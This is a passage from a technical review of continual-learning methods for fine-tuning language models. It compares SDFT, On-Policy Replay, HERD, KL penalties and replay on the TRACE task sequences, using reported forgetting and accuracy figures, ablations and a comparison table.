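Results for SFT conflict similarly. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions, with a reverse KL penalty towards the original model on the answer tokens. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring old skills. The largest coefficient tested was 0.1, so a higher one might have helped, although the penalty was already reducing learning.

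Riemer and colleagues also apply the penalty to the new task's inputs, and they report that some coefficients greatly reduce forgetting without slowing learning. However, their recommended recipe adds next-token training on open web text, chosen to resemble the unpublished pretraining data, so it combines a loss-side and a data-side method. The web text adds compute in proportion to its amount, and one full-length passage per new example doubles the total.

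An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues comes closer to isolating the route, because it keeps the same teacher throughout. The teacher is the one from SDFT, a copy of the model with a demonstration in its prompt. They trained students on tool use in three ways:

- SFT on answers sampled from the teacher, which is a data-side method.
- Matching the teacher's full probabilities along a fixed set of its answers.
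- SDFT itself, which matches the teacher's probabilities along the student's own answers.

Both methods that used the teacher's text did better than ordinary SFT, but neither matched SDFT. The student therefore had to generate the text to get SDFT's results; moving the teacher's information from the data into the loss was not enough on its own. This fits the finding from *RL's Razor* that the source of the answers matters, although it concerns only new-task prompts.

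### SDFT and On-Policy Replay on TRACE

Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared a method they call SDFT with On-Policy Replay (OPR) on the eight TRACE tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they report a BWT of −1.00 and a final accuracy of 61.23 for SDFT, and −2.29 and 65.45 for OPR-RU with a 1 per cent buffer. SDFT thus forgot less, but its final accuracy was about four points lower.

Nearly all of that gap comes from MeetingBank, a council-meeting summarization task, on which SDFT finished at 27.78 and OPR-RU at 63.76. This 36-point difference on one of the eight tasks moves the overall average by 4.5 points. Over the other seven tasks, SDFT averages 66.0 and OPR-RU averages 66.4.

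SDFT did not forget how to summarise meetings, because it never learned. Its MeetingBank score was 26.6 immediately after training on the task, when every other method scored between 68 and 70. BWT misses this kind of failure, but it is easy to recover from the other figures, since for N tasks

mean score at the end = mean score after each task's own stage + (N − 1)/N · BWT

The next table applies this to the stage-by-stage scores, which match the paper's reported BWT only for SDFT and OPR-SC.

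| Method | Mean after each task's own stage | Mean at the end | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 67.6 | 57.7 | −11.3 |
| Gold replay, 1% | 68.8 | 65.5 | −3.7 |
| SDFT, as tested | 62.1 | 61.2 | −1.0 |
| OPR-RU, 1% | 68.7 | 66.1 | −3.0 |
| OPR-SC, 1% | 66.9 | 65.1 | −2.1 |

Poor learning does not fully explain SDFT's low forgetting. Without MeetingBank, its BWT is −1.4, compared with −2.5 for OPR-RU. Most of its forgetting was on C-STANCE, the Chinese stance task, where it lost 6.2 points.

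The paper offers two explanations for the MeetingBank result. One is that the teacher hallucinates in long summaries and passes its errors on to the student. The other is that the KL term keeps the student too close to the teacher when the new task requires a large change. Training loss supports the second, since SDFT's loss levelled off at about ten times OPR-SC's on MeetingBank, Python completion and German simplification.

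Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe SDFT as ordinary cross-entropy plus β times the reverse KL from a teacher copy of the model. A loss of this form would make the cross-entropy plateau. If β is 1 and the teacher gives a gold token a probability of 0.01, the combined loss is lowest when the student gives that token a probability of about 0.28. The cross-entropy on the token therefore settles near 1.3 nats, however long training lasts.

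This differs from SDFT as Shenfeld and colleagues define it, which has no cross-entropy term and uses a teacher that sees a demonstration, pulling the student towards the new task. A teacher copy without a demonstration would act as an ordinary KL penalty on new prompts. The paper lists no coefficient for the term and used the same training settings for every method, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tuned each method separately. The TRACE result is therefore better evidence about a strong penalty on new prompts than about SDFT.

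The methods also had different data. SDFT used none from old tasks, while OPR could draw on all 5,000 training prompts from each one. The scores on MeetingBank, the deciding task, come only from the shorter meetings, because its prompts average 3,550 tokens and the experiments excluded any prompt longer than 2,048.

The results on the other two models are weaker evidence than they seem. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, OPR-RU leads SDFT by 5.0 points based on the individual task scores, but by only 1.2 points without MeetingBank. On Qwen3-8B, most of SDFT's scores also differ from the Qwen2.5 scores by the same suspicious 0.40 points, so the Qwen3-8B results can't count as an independent replication.

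### HERD on a sequence of 25 tasks

Sun and colleagues compared HERD, their combination of self-distillation and drift budgets, with replay and SDFT on a 25-task sequence they call TRACE+17. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 500 examples per task, gave every method that changes the weights the same number of updates, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

Their forgetting measure is like BWT with the sign reversed, except that it counts any improvement as zero. They also measured general ability by the average change on tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense, instruction following and multilingual understanding. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

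| Method | Mean after each task's own stage | Mean at the end | Forgetting | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.9 | 41.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain sequential training (LoRA) | 71.5 | 69.4 | 2.5 | −24.0 |
| Gold replay, uniform sampling | 71.1 | 69.9 | 2.0 | −23.8 |
| OPR-RU | 70.5 | 69.0 | 2.4 | −22.3 |
| SDFT | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −66.5 |
| HERD | 71.3 | 70.6 | 1.0 | −6.3 |

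On the 25 tasks themselves, HERD finished only 0.7 points ahead of gold replay, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.1 to 1.6. Its forgetting was clearly lower than gold replay's by the paper's own measure, but the difference in BWT was not statistically significant. The two measures can give different results because the paper's measure ignores gains, so it counts random fluctuations in a score as forgetting.

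Scores at the end of the sequence also don't show temporary losses. After the twelfth stage, plain sequential training averaged only 37.2 on the first eight tasks, but recovered to 63.7 by the end. HERD's average on these tasks stayed within half a point of 66.4 from the eighth stage onwards. Temporary losses would matter to anyone who releases the model after each stage.

OPR was at a severe disadvantage because Sun and colleagues kept its 1 per cent buffer, which held only five of 500 answers. Late in the sequence, those five answers had to cover as many as 24 earlier tasks, so most tasks had none. Gold replay had a memory of 32,768 tokens, the same as HERD. Given this difference, it is unsurprising that OPR forgot almost as much as plain training and lost 20 points on C-STANCE. The test is weak evidence about how OPR would perform with a reasonable buffer, and it can't show whether a model's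 own answers are better than gold ones.

The advantage in general ability is much larger, at 16 to 18 points over both replay methods. Nearly all of the loss under the other methods was in mathematics and instruction following. After two early tasks with one-letter answers, models trained with either kind of replay answered school mathematics problems with just a number and often got them wrong.

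HERD had direct protection against this because its general probes were different examples from the same mathematics and instruction-following datasets as the tests. OPR had no general data. Gold replay reserved a quarter of its memory for 23 general records, so having some general data doesn't explain the whole gap. But the result shows how well HERD protects skills that its probes cover, and gives much less information about other skills.

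HERD also took the least training time of these methods after plain training. Total training time was 10,463 seconds for plain training, 10,723 for HERD, 15,267 for gold replay and 18,670 for OPR. Replay has to process whole old examples, and OPR also generates new answers to every old prompt. A KL constraint can therefore take less training time than replay if its probes are short and the trainer stores the anchor's outputs.

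### Removing parts of HERD

Sun and colleagues also removed HERD's components one at a time, using a single random seed. Without the previous checkpoint as an anchor, forgetting tripled to 3.0 points, but the worst-affected general skill fell by 14 points, only slightly more than the 13 points with full HERD. Without the original model as an anchor, the mean score on the 25 tasks barely changed, but general ability fell by about 16 points instead of 6. Mathematics dropped from 88.5 to 39.5, compared with 82.3 under full HERD. The two anchors therefore protect different things, as they were designed to.

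With neither anchor, forgetting reached 4.4 points, worse than plain sequential training, so self-distillation on new prompts did not prevent forgetting by itself in this test. A related method that also distils from a better-informed copy of the model but does not limit drift lost 25.5 points of general ability.

Two of the other variants allow a closer comparison of the loss and data routes than the main results do:

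| Method | Old examples in memory | How it uses them | Training on new answers | Forgetting | Worst general skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold replay | Random | Cross-entropy on gold answers | Cross-entropy | 2.0 | −67.5 |
| HERD with random memory | Random | KL budget | Self-distillation | 2.0 | −12.5 |
| HERD with cross-entropy | Hardest | KL budget | Cross-entropy | 1.8 | −32.0 |
| Full HERD | Hardest | KL budget | Self-distillation | 1.0 | −13.0 |

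With randomly chosen old examples, a KL budget and gold replay led to the same forgetting on the 25 tasks. HERD's lead on these tasks therefore seems to come from choosing hard examples rather than simply from putting the constraint in the loss. The third row uses ordinary cross-entropy on the new task, as replay does, and its forgetting is close to gold replay's. Seed-to-seed variation could produce differences of up to about 0.9 points, so the gap between 1.8 and 2.0 is within that range, and HERD's gain from hard examples is only just outside it.

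For general skills, the KL budget did far better than replay, even when training on new answers used cross-entropy. It likely helps that the budget's target is the original model's own style of answer and that its weight rises when drift exceeds the budget. In one run, the rising weight brought drift from the original model down from 0.192 to below 0.05 nats per token within the first stage. Replay with a fixed share of the batch can't adjust to drift in this way.

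The budget was only part of the explanation. The cross-entropy version stayed within both budgets at the end of training but lost 12.3 points of general ability, about twice as much as full HERD. Sun and colleagues suggest that the teacher's softer targets limit drift on prompts that the probes don't cover. If so, limiting drift on old prompts and making the new answers easier to learn are useful together.

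### Low forgetting without learning

SDFT had the lowest forgetting of any trained model in the main comparison, at 0.3 points, but it finished with a mean score of 2.1 per cent. Its score had little room to fall, because it averaged only 2.4 per cent immediately after each stage. In the same study, a method that freezes the weights and edits the instructions given to the model also had forgetting of 0.3 points, and it finished at 43.3 per cent, barely above the untrained model's 41.9.

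Sun and colleagues trace SDFT's collapse to its teacher prompt, which contains a demonstration and an instruction to write a new answer "including the thinking process". In the collapsed run, the demonstrations were often labels of one to three tokens, so the teacher generated a thinking process that the demonstrations did not contain. The training program cut the student's answers off at 1,024 tokens and still trained on them, so the student had no practice ending its answers.

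The problem then grew from stage to stage. The share of test answers that ran to the 5,120-token limit rose from 1 per cent after the first stage to 21 per cent after the fourth, 74 per cent after the eighth and 94 per cent after the twelfth. By the twelfth stage, 95 per cent of answers also repeated the teacher's instruction word for word. The training loss did not reveal this. It stayed below 0.01 because the teacher was a moving average of the student and drifted with it. *Denser ≠ Better* found a similar feedback loop in SDPO, where the repeated text was a formatting command.

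SDFT doesn't always break down on short demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SDFT raised its accuracy from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent, and its average answer shortened only from 4,612 to 4,180 tokens. SFT on the same data lowered accuracy to 23.5 per cent. But the model already reasoned at length and was trained in a single stage, so the experiment didn't test whether small faults build up across stages.

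The method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues call SDFT also completed the same first eight tasks without collapsing, with a final FOMC score of 69.4, for example. The two papers evidently tested very different procedures under the same name, so neither result should be treated as a general assessment of SDFT.

Even among methods that work, reducing forgetting can also reduce learning. HERD sets a budget for drift from the previous checkpoint. When Sun and colleagues tightened it from 0.05 to 0.02 nats per token, forgetting fell from 1.0 to 0.5 points, so the tighter budget was better by that measure alone. But the mean score on tasks, each measured right after its own training stage, fell from 71.3 to 69.5, and the final mean fell from 70.6 to 69.1.

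### Properties of each method

The table compares the main methods by how they work, since the experiments differ too much for a single ranking. "Indirectly" means a method controls something other than the outputs on old prompts and relies on its link to those outputs. An old error is a wrong answer the model gave to an old prompt before the current stage.

| Method | Limits drift on old prompts? | Limits build-up over many stages? | Effect on the new task's gradient | Can correct old errors? | What it stores | Extra cost |
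|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on new prompts | Indirectly | Only on new prompts, with a fixed anchor | Opposes it with a fixed weight | No | Anchor model | One more forward pass per step |
| EWC and CPO | Indirectly, through the weights | Largely, in CPO's tests on larger models | Holds back important weights | No | Old weights and a record of which ones matter | Small per step; EWC also needs a Fisher estimate |
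| KL penalty on old prompts | Yes, on the stored ones | Only with a fixed anchor | Opposes it with a fixed weight | No | Old prompts, answers and an anchor | Up to about 2.5 times the compute of SFT |
| HERD | Yes, on its probes | For the original model's skills, but not for later ones | Opposes it more strongly when drift exceeds the budget | No | A small memory of old examples and the anchors' outputs | 3% more time in its own test |
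| Distillation from old checkpoints | Reduces it afterwards | Yes, if each skill keeps its own checkpoint | None | Only if the teacher was right | Old prompts and checkpoints | An additional training stage |
| SDFT | Indirectly | No | Usually makes it smaller | No | Nothing from old tasks | About 4 times the training time of SFT |
| Rewritten answers | Indirectly | No | Usually makes it smaller | No | Nothing from old tasks | Generating and checking new answers |
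| Gold replay | Partly, by pulling towards gold answers | Yes, on stored examples, since the targets never change | Opposes it with a fixed weight | Yes | Old prompts and gold answers | More training text |
| Replay of unfiltered own answers | Yes, with sampling noise | Only if the trainer keeps the first answers | Opposes it with a fixed weight | No | Old prompts, or a way to generate them | Generation and more training text |
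| On-Policy Replay | Partly, by pulling towards answers that pass the filter | No, because it replaces the answers after each stage | Opposes it with a fixed weight | Sometimes, when the filter checks correctness | All old prompts, and gold answers for OPR-RU | New answers to every old prompt after each stage |
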